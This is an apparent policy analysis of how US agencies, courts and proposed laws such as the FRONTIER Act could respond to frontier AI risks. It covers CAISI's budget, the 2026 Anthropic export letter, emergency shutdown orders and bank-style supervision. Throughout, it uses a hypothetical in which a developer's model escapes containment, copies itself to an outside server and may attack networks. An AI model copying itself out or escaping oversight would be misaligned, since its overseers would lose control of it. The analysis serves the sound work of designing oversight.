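CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, it signs voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, mainly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It cannot inspect a company, impose a fine or require a developer to hand over a model. If CAISI heard a rumor about the California developer's escaped model, it could ask to see the logs, but the developer could refuse.

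CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million, because CAISI can also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. CAISI has had some very strong researchers for its size, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI and has since left CAISI.

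CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director has filled in since. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

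In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let the center publish where possible. The Associated Press said in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That seems slightly overstated, because NIST lists newer work on Chinese models and a guide to preparing for incidents during training and testing. The guide is relevant to an escaped model, but developers don't have to follow it.

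### Agencies with other powers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need an export license. It can subpoena records and fine violators. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, and in 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees to oversee all American exports of sensitive commercial technology. Its main work on AI has been restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In 2024 BIS also proposed requiring quarterly reports on the large training runs covered by President Biden's 2023 executive order, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

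BIS has no rule requiring a developer to report an escape. Even if the California model copied itself to a server abroad, the developer might not have broken an export rule. The Biden administration had put some model weights on the list of controlled technology, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. It has the expertise to test a model's hacking skills, and it opened an AI Security Center in 2023. The government does not publish the NSA's headcount or budget. The agency has no general power to give orders to private AI developers, and it would be an odd choice for a public regulator because it could rarely explain its decisions.

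The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue most companies for unfair or deceptive practices and can demand documents before it sues. For fiscal 2026 it asked Congress for $383.6 million and 1,100 staff to cover most of the economy. Many of its AI cases have concerned false or misleading claims. In 2024 it announced five cases against companies that it said had exaggerated what their AI could do or had used AI to mislead people. In 2025 it set aside its order against one of these companies, the maker of a writing tool called Rytr, because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. That year it also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots.

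The FTC might have a case against the California developer if the company had publicly promised to report escapes. The agency would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is hard when no customer has used the model. It also usually could not fine the company for a first offense.

The Justice Department has more than 100,000 employees, many of them in the FBI, the federal prisons and the U.S. attorneys' offices. It represents most other agencies in court and has prosecuted people for smuggling AI chips to China. Federal hacking laws generally require intent, so they are hard to apply to a company whose model broke into a server on its own. Keeping quiet about the break-in is probably not a federal crime, although lying to FBI agents who asked about it would be.

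### The executive order of June 2

The government's voluntary testing program began after the AI developer Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorize a mandatory license for new models. It also directs the Justice Department to prioritize cases against people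 who use AI to break into computers.

The Treasury Department, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA lead the program. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that major developers could decline to take part. The order also makes the government's access to a model depend on a planned release. The California developer was using its model only inside the company, so it might never have reached the point of offering access.

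The administration reportedly finished the details of the program in early August but did not publish them. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still did not know, among other things, which models the program covers.

### The export order of June 12

On June 12, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban, which it sent to Anthropic in a letter, covered foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone within hours.

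The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specifics but seemed to concern a way around Fable's safeguards. It said this method had turned up only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the method could make Fable work as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

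No neutral official had the job of deciding who was right. CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company privately that it now needs a license for certain exports. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

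Letting a foreigner use an AI model over the internet may not count as an export. Under the regulations, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code, so the company has released neither. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The letter applied to foreigners from every country, although the regulation it cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China.

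The government could reply that foreign labs can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The risk is real, but under BIS's own rules, potential access to technology does not count as a release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) finds the government's authority plausible on its face but far from clear for remote use. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

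The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days without the models.

The episode shows that the government can stop a model within hours without an AI safety statute, at least when the developer complies. But Commerce did not have to publish a standard, show its evidence or hear from Anthropic first, and the 2018 export control law exempts BIS decisions from much of the usual court review. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models if a statute sets a fair and transparent process.

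A letter like this would also do little about the escaped model. If the California developer's staff were all U.S. citizens, the letter would hardly affect how the company handled a model it used only internally.

Other developers evidently noticed what had happened to Anthropic. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that testing is now voluntary in name only. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise describes the Anthropic letter as the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed.

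Just Security argued in another article that courts would immediately stop a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. But a court can act only if someone sues, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to wait a few weeks for approval than to sue. So the administration may be able to run an informal licensing system for some time without defending it in court.

### Plans for a larger federal office

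Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed the events of June partly on "no hiring of experts," PYMNTS reported. Members of Congress have proposed three quite different ways to build a federal office for frontier AI.

| Proposal | Money | Powers | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| June discussion draft | $100 million a year for CAISI | CAISI leaves NIST, writes regulations and licenses private auditors | Higher pay for technical experts |
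| House Science Committee bill, H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Voluntary testing only | Higher pay for up to 15 experts |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No amount stated | A new Under Secretary writes regulations, licenses IVOs and receives incident reports | No special provision |

The amounts in the table are authorizations, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored all three measures, has said CAISI likely needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January that the center could use more resources.

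The Science Committee advanced its bill on June 25, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Some members wanted more than $20 million, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would put CAISI into law for five years, making it harder for an administration to abolish. It would also let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council, which might have helped in June, when CAISI's findings seem to have had little effect.

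But the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) denies CAISI's director any regulatory or enforcement authority. It also bars federal, state and local governments from regulating an activity by using information that a developer gave CAISI about it. This restriction makes sense as a way to encourage openness, but in the California case, the developer could tell CAISI about the escape and then argue that no regulator may use the information. Congress could prevent this by exempting any incident that the law already requires a developer to report.

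The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem, since it gives a new official many duties and very few resources. The July text creates the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of its definitions section. It has no section establishing an office, authorizing money or allowing higher pay for experts, and it never mentions CAISI. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. The new official would have 180 days to write most of the rules, little time even for an agency that already has a staff.

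The bill's registration fee is meant to cover the cost of handling registration statements, so it could not fund a team of investigators. The revised bill that Rep. Lori Trahan outlined in November will need to give the Under Secretary a budget and hiring powers if the new office is to do its job.

### How many people the work would take

This rough estimate of what these budgets could buy assumes a federal office that tests every new frontier model itself, reads every incident report and investigates serious incidents. The inputs are assumptions, not official figures.

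| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| New models per developer each year | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Person-days to evaluate one model | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Incident reports a year | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| Person-days on evaluations | 1,200 | 6,400 | 21,600 |
| Person-days on incident reports | 354 | 1,180 | 3,540 |
| Person-days on developers' safety documents | 300 | 600 | 900 |
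| Total person-days | 1,854 | 8,180 | 26,040 |
| Staff needed | 14 | 61 | 195 |

In the middle case, eight people spend 20 working days on each model, which roughly fits the executive order's 30-day window. All three cases assume that nine out of ten incident reports take two days of staff time to review and the tenth takes 100 days, or five people for four weeks. Reviewing each developer's frameworks and audit reports takes another 60 days a year. Each specialist works 200 days a year after leave and training, and the office needs one manager, lawyer or support worker for every two specialists.

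Evaluations take up almost 80% of staff time in the middle case, so the estimate depends mostly on how many models the office tests and how thoroughly. If private IVOs did the testing, as the FRONTIER Act proposes for the largest developers, the middle estimate would fall to about 13 people, plus those who write the rules and license the IVOs. The estimate does not include finding incidents that developers do not report. Discovering the California escape without a tip would take additional staff who regularly look inside companies.

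CAISI is probably too small for the middle case. If an employee costs about $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, $15 million would pay for about 50 people with nothing left for computing, so the actual number must be lower. Some of the staff also write standards or study Chinese models. IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, argues that $15 million is too little even for the tasks the administration has already given it.

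At the same cost per person, the middle case comes to about $18 million a year before computing, nearly all of the Science Committee's $20 million. The high case comes to about $59 million, which would leave about $41 million of the June draft's $100 million for computing.

The UK AI Security Institute is much closer to the size an American office would need. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts its annual budget at eight times CAISI's, probably because it leaves out CAISI's loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. In the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The institute's size has given it expertise and influence, but like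 CAISI, it has no power to regulate companies or enforce rules against them.

### Whether only the federal government can do this

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, makes the main argument for building federal capacity now. Bullock thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two, and that the government might then have to regulate it heavily. In Bullock's view, states could not do this because they have far less money and expertise and because national security is a federal responsibility. Bullock argues that Congress should start building a competent agency before it needs one, because doing so takes years.

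Bullock also values the federal government's long experience writing detailed regulations. For example, California requires developers to publish a safety framework, but xAI can comply with a brief and general one. A federal agency with the power to set a minimum standard could require more.

The claim about resources is true of the federal government as a whole, but not yet of the part that works on frontier models. California could easily match CAISI's $15 million, but it would have more trouble getting classified intelligence about foreign threats or supervising a developer that moved to Texas. The British institute, which is only about three years old, suggests that a government willing to pay can build expertise fairly quickly.

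Federal pay is one obstacle to hiring. The ordinary salary scale stops a little below $200,000, while leading labs can pay senior researchers several times as much. The Science Committee's bill would let 15 experts earn up to the vice president's salary, just under $300,000. That would help, since some people will take a pay cut for public service, but 15 is only about a quarter of the staff in the middle estimate.

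Political control may be harder to fix. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has seemed skeptical of AI safety concerns and might not make enforcement a priority. Bullock still favors passing a law, with narrower preemption than the June draft's, so that the powers exist when a more willing administration wants them. That is a good argument for creating the powers, but researchers who see a director removed after four days, or who cannot publish their findings, can find other jobs before then. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more influence and money. They may be right, but those ties would also make its findings less credible when they involved a company the president favored or disliked.

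A testing deadline could also allow some models to be released untested, even if the federal office had enough staff for an average year. Under the proposal described by the Institute for Security and Technology, a developer could release its model if CAISI did not finish testing on time. The middle estimate includes 32 evaluators, enough to test four models at once. If competing labs finished six models in the same month, two could be released untested. Testing all six on time would take 48 evaluators, 50% more than the yearly average requires. If Congress instead made developers wait for the results, a short-staffed office could delay a safe model for months.

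## Court limits on federal penalties and shutdown orders

A federal office with enough staff could still lose in court. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has cut back agencies' power to interpret statutes and collect fines, and it has ended most of their independence from the president. The FRONTIER Act would avoid many of these problems. It would require the government to go to court for every fine, but it would let the Commerce Secretary stop a dangerous model before having to defend the decision.

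### Vague duties and clear authority

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice, called *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A fisheries agency had interpreted an unclear law as allowing it to make herring boats pay for the observers they carried. The Court ruled 6–3 that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can give weight to an agency's experience.

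Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, for instance by authorizing it to define a term. A judge then reviews whether the agency stayed within that authority and gave good reasons.

The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification of a model. But the House text does not authorize the Under Secretary to define "loss of control," the term that decides whether the California developer had to report. Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow." The Under Secretary could publish guidance saying that any escape from a test environment counts, but a judge could disagree and rule for the developer. The sponsors could fix this by adding a sentence that lets the Under Secretary define the term.

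Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let it push the industry from coal to cleaner sources.

Suppose Congress told developers only to take reasonable steps to mitigate catastrophic risk, and let the Commerce Department write the detailed rules. Courts would probably uphold a rule requiring developers to test their containment before using a model internally, but probably not one requiring the department's permission for every training run above 10^26 operations, because Congress had never mentioned a licensing system. It is harder to predict whether they would uphold a rule that made a developer delay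 a release until it fixed a known weakness. The Supreme Court has never said exactly how important a question must be to count as major, so a cautious agency might not write such a rule.

A vague duty is also a poor basis for a fine. In 2012 the Court set aside sanctions against two television networks because regulators had not given them fair notice that a brief swear word or moment of nudity would count as indecent. A developer could also claim lack of fair notice if the government fined it for "unreasonable" containment that many of its competitors also used. That claim would be much weaker if the fine were for missing a 72-hour deadline.

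The FRONTIER Act has few vague duties of this kind. A very large developer that rejects its licensed auditor's recommendations must describe its response, but the bill sets no penalty for an inadequate response. This makes the bill easier to defend in court but also weakens the duty to make models safe.

Challenges to the rules could continue for years. Under a 2024 ruling, a company generally has six years to sue from the time a regulation first harms it, so a lab founded in 2032 could challenge a rule that the Commerce Department wrote in 2027.

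### Fines and juries

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal civil suits like those that English common-law courts once heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court applied it to fines that an agency imposes on its own. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, of misleading investors, held a hearing before its own judge, and fined him and his firm $300,000. The Court ruled 6–3 that they were entitled to a jury, because the fine was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

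Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties. Two years later, a dispute over cellphone location data showed that many of those statutes might survive.

In 2018, news reports revealed that phone companies had not protected their customers' locations. A Missouri sheriff, for example, had obtained location data by uploading irrelevant documents in place of a warrant. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated and ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. Both paid and then sued, arguing that the FCC had denied them a jury trial.

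The companies lost 8–1 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FCC's orders had never required them to pay. If a company ignores such an order, the FCC cannot seize its property, charge interest or hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could have taken Jarkesy's fine out of his wages. To collect an FCC fine, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case to a jury, which gives the FCC's findings no weight.

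Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with this view of the jury right but thought the companies should get another chance to contest the fines. The FCC's orders had told them to pay within 30 days, so Thomas doubted that they had paid voluntarily. Companies now know they can refuse to pay, and the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more of them may do so and wait to see whether the government sues.

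An agency can therefore still investigate a company, publish findings and propose a fine. It may also be able to hold a binding hearing if the company agrees to give up its right to a jury. Agencies can probably still impose binding fines in a few areas that courts traditionally treat as exceptions, such as immigration and foreign commerce. The foreign commerce exception might cover export controls.

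A fine for failing to report an AI incident could arguably qualify for an exception too. In 1977 the Court let an agency impose workplace safety fines without a jury, partly because common law had no similar claim. Common law had no duty to report an escaped AI model either. But the Court read the 1977 case narrowly in *Jarkesy*, and a developer's lie about an escape would closely resemble fraud. Congress would therefore take a risk by relying on this exception.

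Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, would have to sue for the $1 million daily penalty. Under a 1987 Supreme Court decision on water pollution, a jury would decide whether the developer had broken the law and the judge would set the amount.

The disadvantage is that the Under Secretary can't start a case if the Justice Department is too busy or unwilling to sue. Congress could let the Under Secretary sue without the department, an option the Congressional Research Service discusses for agencies in general. That would help when the department is too busy, but it would do little to stop a president who wanted to protect the company, because the president could still control the Under Secretary.

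### Appointing and firing the officials

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates the most senior federal officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress can let a department head alone appoint "inferior" officers. The FRONTIER Act has the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary, so the appointment is valid only if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer.

Whether an official is an "inferior officer," whom Congress can let a department head appoint without Senate confirmation, depends mostly on supervision. In 2021 the Supreme Court found that the patent system violated the Appointments Clause because department heads had appointed judges whose decisions no Senate-confirmed official could review. In 2025 it upheld the appointment of a panel of health experts because the health secretary could fire the members and block their recommendations.

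The Under Secretary would write national rules and license auditors, which seems like the work of a senior officer, and the bill doesn't explicitly let the Commerce Secretary overrule those decisions. But the Secretary could presumably fire the Under Secretary at any time, and a court would probably find that this power and the Secretary's general authority over the department provide enough supervision. The sponsors could remove most of the doubt by explicitly letting the Secretary review the Under Secretary's decisions, or all of it by requiring Senate confirmation.

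If a court found a violation, it might order a new proceeding before a properly appointed official, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause*. A developer could also ask a court to cancel rules that the Under Secretary wrote. The shutdown power is safer from such a challenge because the bill gives it to the Commerce Secretary, whom the Senate has confirmed.

Some people would prefer an AI regulator that the president could not control. For most of the last century, Congress could create one by putting a commission in charge and letting the president fire its members only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

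In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* 6–3. Roberts wrote that an agency uses the president's executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them, so the president must be able to fire the people who run it. The dissenters answered that the Constitution mentions removal only by impeachment, and that Congress had relied on independent agencies since 1887.

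The Court left open an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its unusual history. On the same day, it ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as a narrow one about the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads it more broadly, as upholding the governors' protection from being fired at will. Either way, it would be hard to argue that a new AI agency shares the central bank's history.

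Congress could still create a commission with members from both parties and require a quorum, or votes from both parties, before the commission acted. These rules would make it harder for one party to use the commission against a disfavored company. They would also slow the commission down, which is a serious problem if a model has escaped. And a president could stop the commission from acting by firing enough members.

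An independent body that only investigated incidents and published its findings might have a better chance of surviving a court challenge. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which might not count as executive. The Court did not decide whether Congress could protect officials who have only those powers. If Congress can, an investigator could publicly report the California escape even if the president preferred to keep it quiet, but someone else would have to bring the case.

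*Slaughter* doesn't threaten the FRONTIER Act, because nobody in the bill's chain of command is protected from being fired. But that also means enforcement depends on the president's willingness. The Attorney General "may" sue and the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, but neither is required to act.

### How the emergency order works

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, including its internal use, only if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk, foreseeable and material, that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

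| Stage | Requirement | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk; notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| Hearing | The developer applies within 10 days; the Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" | Decision within 30 days of the application |
| Final order | A written finding with facts and reasons | Lapses after 90 days |
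| Renewal | A new finding based on current facts | Up to 90 days each time |
| Court review | The developer sues in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. | The court sets a schedule within 10 days, but has no deadline to decide |

The order takes effect when the government delivers it. It covers modified versions of the model and, in many cases, later models trained on its outputs, so the developer can't avoid it by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. Anyone who violates the order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

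A provisional order doesn't need a technical assessment, and the Secretary can skip advance notice by explaining in writing why there is no time for it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. In principle, the government could therefore order a model shut down on the day it learned of the danger, much as it did with the export order in June. Unlike that order, a provisional order would have a clear basis in statute, so the major questions doctrine should not be an obstacle.

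### Whether the order is fair to the developer

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, which usually means a hearing first. The Supreme Court has long made an exception for emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), better known for allowing federal standards that states could choose to enforce, the Court let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, with a hearing afterward.

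The mining law worked faster for companies, however. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. An AI developer could wait 30 days for a decision after asking for a hearing. It could also ask the Secretary to cancel the order, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. In 1988 the Court approved a possible 90-day wait for a bank officer whom regulators had suspended, but a grand jury had already indicted him. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines would probably satisfy the Constitution, though 30 days is a long time for a company whose main product is offline.

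The hearing favors the developer in some ways. The Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and carries the burden of proof. The Secretary also can't issue a final order before deciding the developer's case, and a late decision doesn't extend the provisional order past 45 days. But the bill doesn't define how much evidence is "adequate," and the Secretary who issued the order, or a hearing officer the Secretary chose, runs the hearing. Courts usually allow an agency to act as both accuser and judge as long as an independent court can review the result.

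Under the bill, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. This leaves a gap, because if the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse, the developer may never get a judge to consider whether the evidence supported it. The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might not learn of a shutdown, although congressional committees would get a copy of the order within three days.

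A developer that defied a provisional order for all 45 days could owe up to $450 million. It would surely argue that a court must consider whether the order was valid before imposing that penalty. The bill explicitly bars that argument only for final orders. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that people prosecuted for breaking wartime price limits could be barred from challenging the limits at trial, but those people had been able to challenge the limits in a separate court. A developer might have no similar way to challenge a provisional order.

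Congress could close the gap by letting a developer ask the district court to suspend a provisional order after, say, ten days. The model would stay off while the judge considered the request. This would limit the damage from a mistaken or political order without delaying the response to a real emergency.

Once the order is final, the court can set it aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious," or unlawful. The judge checks whether the agency reasonably explained its decision and usually defers to the agency on technical facts. After *Loper Bright*, the judge would not defer to the Secretary on the meaning of "imminent catastrophic risk."

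### What the order would do about the escaped model

The California developer has to report any loss of control, but the Secretary can issue an order only if the danger is much greater. The Secretary could probably issue one if a model had started breaking into hospital networks, but perhaps not if it had only copied itself to a rented server.

Even then, the order would restrict only the developer's own development, deployment and internal use of the model, and would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly help them. A company in Nevada whose server is running the escaped copy is none of these. The Secretary could make the developer shut down the original and stop training similar models, but would need the Nevada company's cooperation, or some legal power other than section 8, to get its server turned off. Congress should extend emergency orders to anyone who knowingly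 hosts an escaped model, with a quick way for the host to object.

Section 8 could also complicate an ordinary lawsuit, because a developer could sue over any federal attempt outside that section to restrict its model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Justice Department asked a judge to make a large developer follow its own containment procedures, the company might object that the government was evading section 8. The government would have to show that it was enforcing the developer's existing duties, and it would be safer not to describe the risk as "imminent" in its complaint.

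### From the tip to the penalty

Suppose again that the developer's report was due on March 4 and that an employee's tip reaches the Under Secretary on June 12. The bill gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power, so the government would have to start with what the employee knows and whatever the company agrees to share. The emergency order dates below follow the bill's limits, while the lawsuit dates are rough guesses based on how long federal civil cases usually take to reach trial.

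| Time after the tip | Lawsuit over the missing report | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Commerce officials review the tip and contact the Justice Department | The Secretary serves a provisional order |
| By day 52 | Government lawyers interview the employee and prepare a complaint | The Secretary issues a final order, or the provisional one lapses |
| Months 3 to 6 | The government sues, and the developer asks the judge to dismiss the case | A court reviews the final order; the Secretary renews it or lets it lapse |
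| Months 6 to 24 | Each side collects documents and testimony | More renewals, if the danger continues |
| About 3 years | A jury decides whether the developer broke the law, and the judge sets a penalty | Any appeal has probably ended |
| 4 years or more | The developer pays, if it loses its appeal | |

A settlement could end the lawsuit much sooner. The government could also ask the judge for a temporary order requiring the developer to file its report, and might get one within days or weeks. Such an order needs no jury, because it is meant to make the company comply, not to punish it.

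An agency fine on the FCC's model probably wouldn't be faster than a lawsuit. The FCC sent its notices to the phone companies in 2020, two years after the news reports, and issued its final orders in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the process in 2026. An AI agency could move more quickly in a simple case, and its published findings might embarrass a company into paying. But if the company refused, the government would have to start over before a jury. When a company fails to file a required report, it makes more sense for the government to sue at once.

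The developer would probably file its report as soon as the government sued, to stop the daily penalties. If the government sued four months after the tip, the maximum penalty would be about $220 million. The developer could argue that this was an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveler had tried to leave the country without reporting $357,144 in cash, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government could not keep all of it. The money was legal, and failing to report it had caused little harm.

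The Court has not decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects companies. If it does, the government could still defend a large fine by arguing that hiding an escaped model is far more dangerous than hiding cash. That argument would be strong if the model had attacked someone during the months when the company hid its escape, and weaker if the model had done no harm.

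## Banking law: examiners inside the company, paid for by fees

A lawsuit over the unreported escape could take three years or more and could not begin until someone outside the company learned what had happened. Bank regulators rely less on lawsuits and tips. Their examiners read a bank's records and question its staff while the bank is operating, and at the largest banks they stay all year. Regulators call this supervision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited it as a precedent for putting outside evaluators inside AI labs.

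### How supervision works

A bank needs a charter, which is a license to operate, from either a state or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury Department bureau that has chartered national banks since 1863. Before granting a charter, the OCC reviews the founders' money, plans and experience, and it can attach conditions to it. Once the bank opens, OCC examiners may look at all of its affairs and question its officers under oath.

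Federal regulators must examine most banks on site every 12 months, or every 18 months for small, healthy ones. They grade each bank from 1 (the best) to 5 on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes, and give it an overall rating. If they find a problem, they can respond in several ways.

| Response | Public? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rating | No | Can raise the bank's fees and block its mergers |
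| Written finding | No | Tells the directors what to fix |
| Memorandum of understanding | No | Commits the bank to a plan, but no court can enforce it |
| Formal order | Usually | Binds the bank, and a court can enforce it |
| Civil penalty | Yes | Costs up to about $2.5 million a day in the worst cases |
| Closure | Yes | Ends the bank's business |

Regulators handle most problems privately, because a bank that needs its regulator's approval for its next merger has good reason to cooperate. Regulators keep ratings secret partly because a bad one could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. But the secrecy also protects regulators from criticism, since outsiders cannot see when a bank has ignored a warning for a year.

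### Sharing the work with states

Roughly four-fifths of American banks have state charters. Each answers to both a state banking department and a federal regulator, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Since 1991 Congress has let the federal regulator accept a state's examination in alternate years if it considers the state's work good enough. At larger banks, state and federal examiners usually work together.

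This arrangement does not commandeer state officials, because the state examines banks under its own law, and if it stopped, the federal regulator would do every examination itself. It works because most states already had bank examiners. California receives AI incident reports but has no comparable staff of AI lab examiners to contribute. Having state and federal examiners alternate years would also suit AI poorly. A developer could train several new models between federal visits, so a joint team would make more sense.

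### Who pays

In fiscal 2024 the OCC had roughly 3,500 employees, about two-thirds of them examiners, to supervise a little over 1,000 banks. It gets no yearly appropriation from Congress. It collected about $1.2 billion that year, nearly all of it in fees from those banks. Larger banks pay more, and banks that need more attention pay a surcharge of 50% for an overall rating of 3 and 100% for a rating of 4 or 5.

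Fees can also make a regulator depend on the companies it oversees. Washington Mutual supplied at least 12% of the revenue of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched from the OCC to that office in 2007 and took its fees with it. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office. An AI regulator funded by five companies would depend even more on each of them. The danger is smaller if the companies cannot switch regulators, so Congress should name one federal agency and make the fee compulsory.

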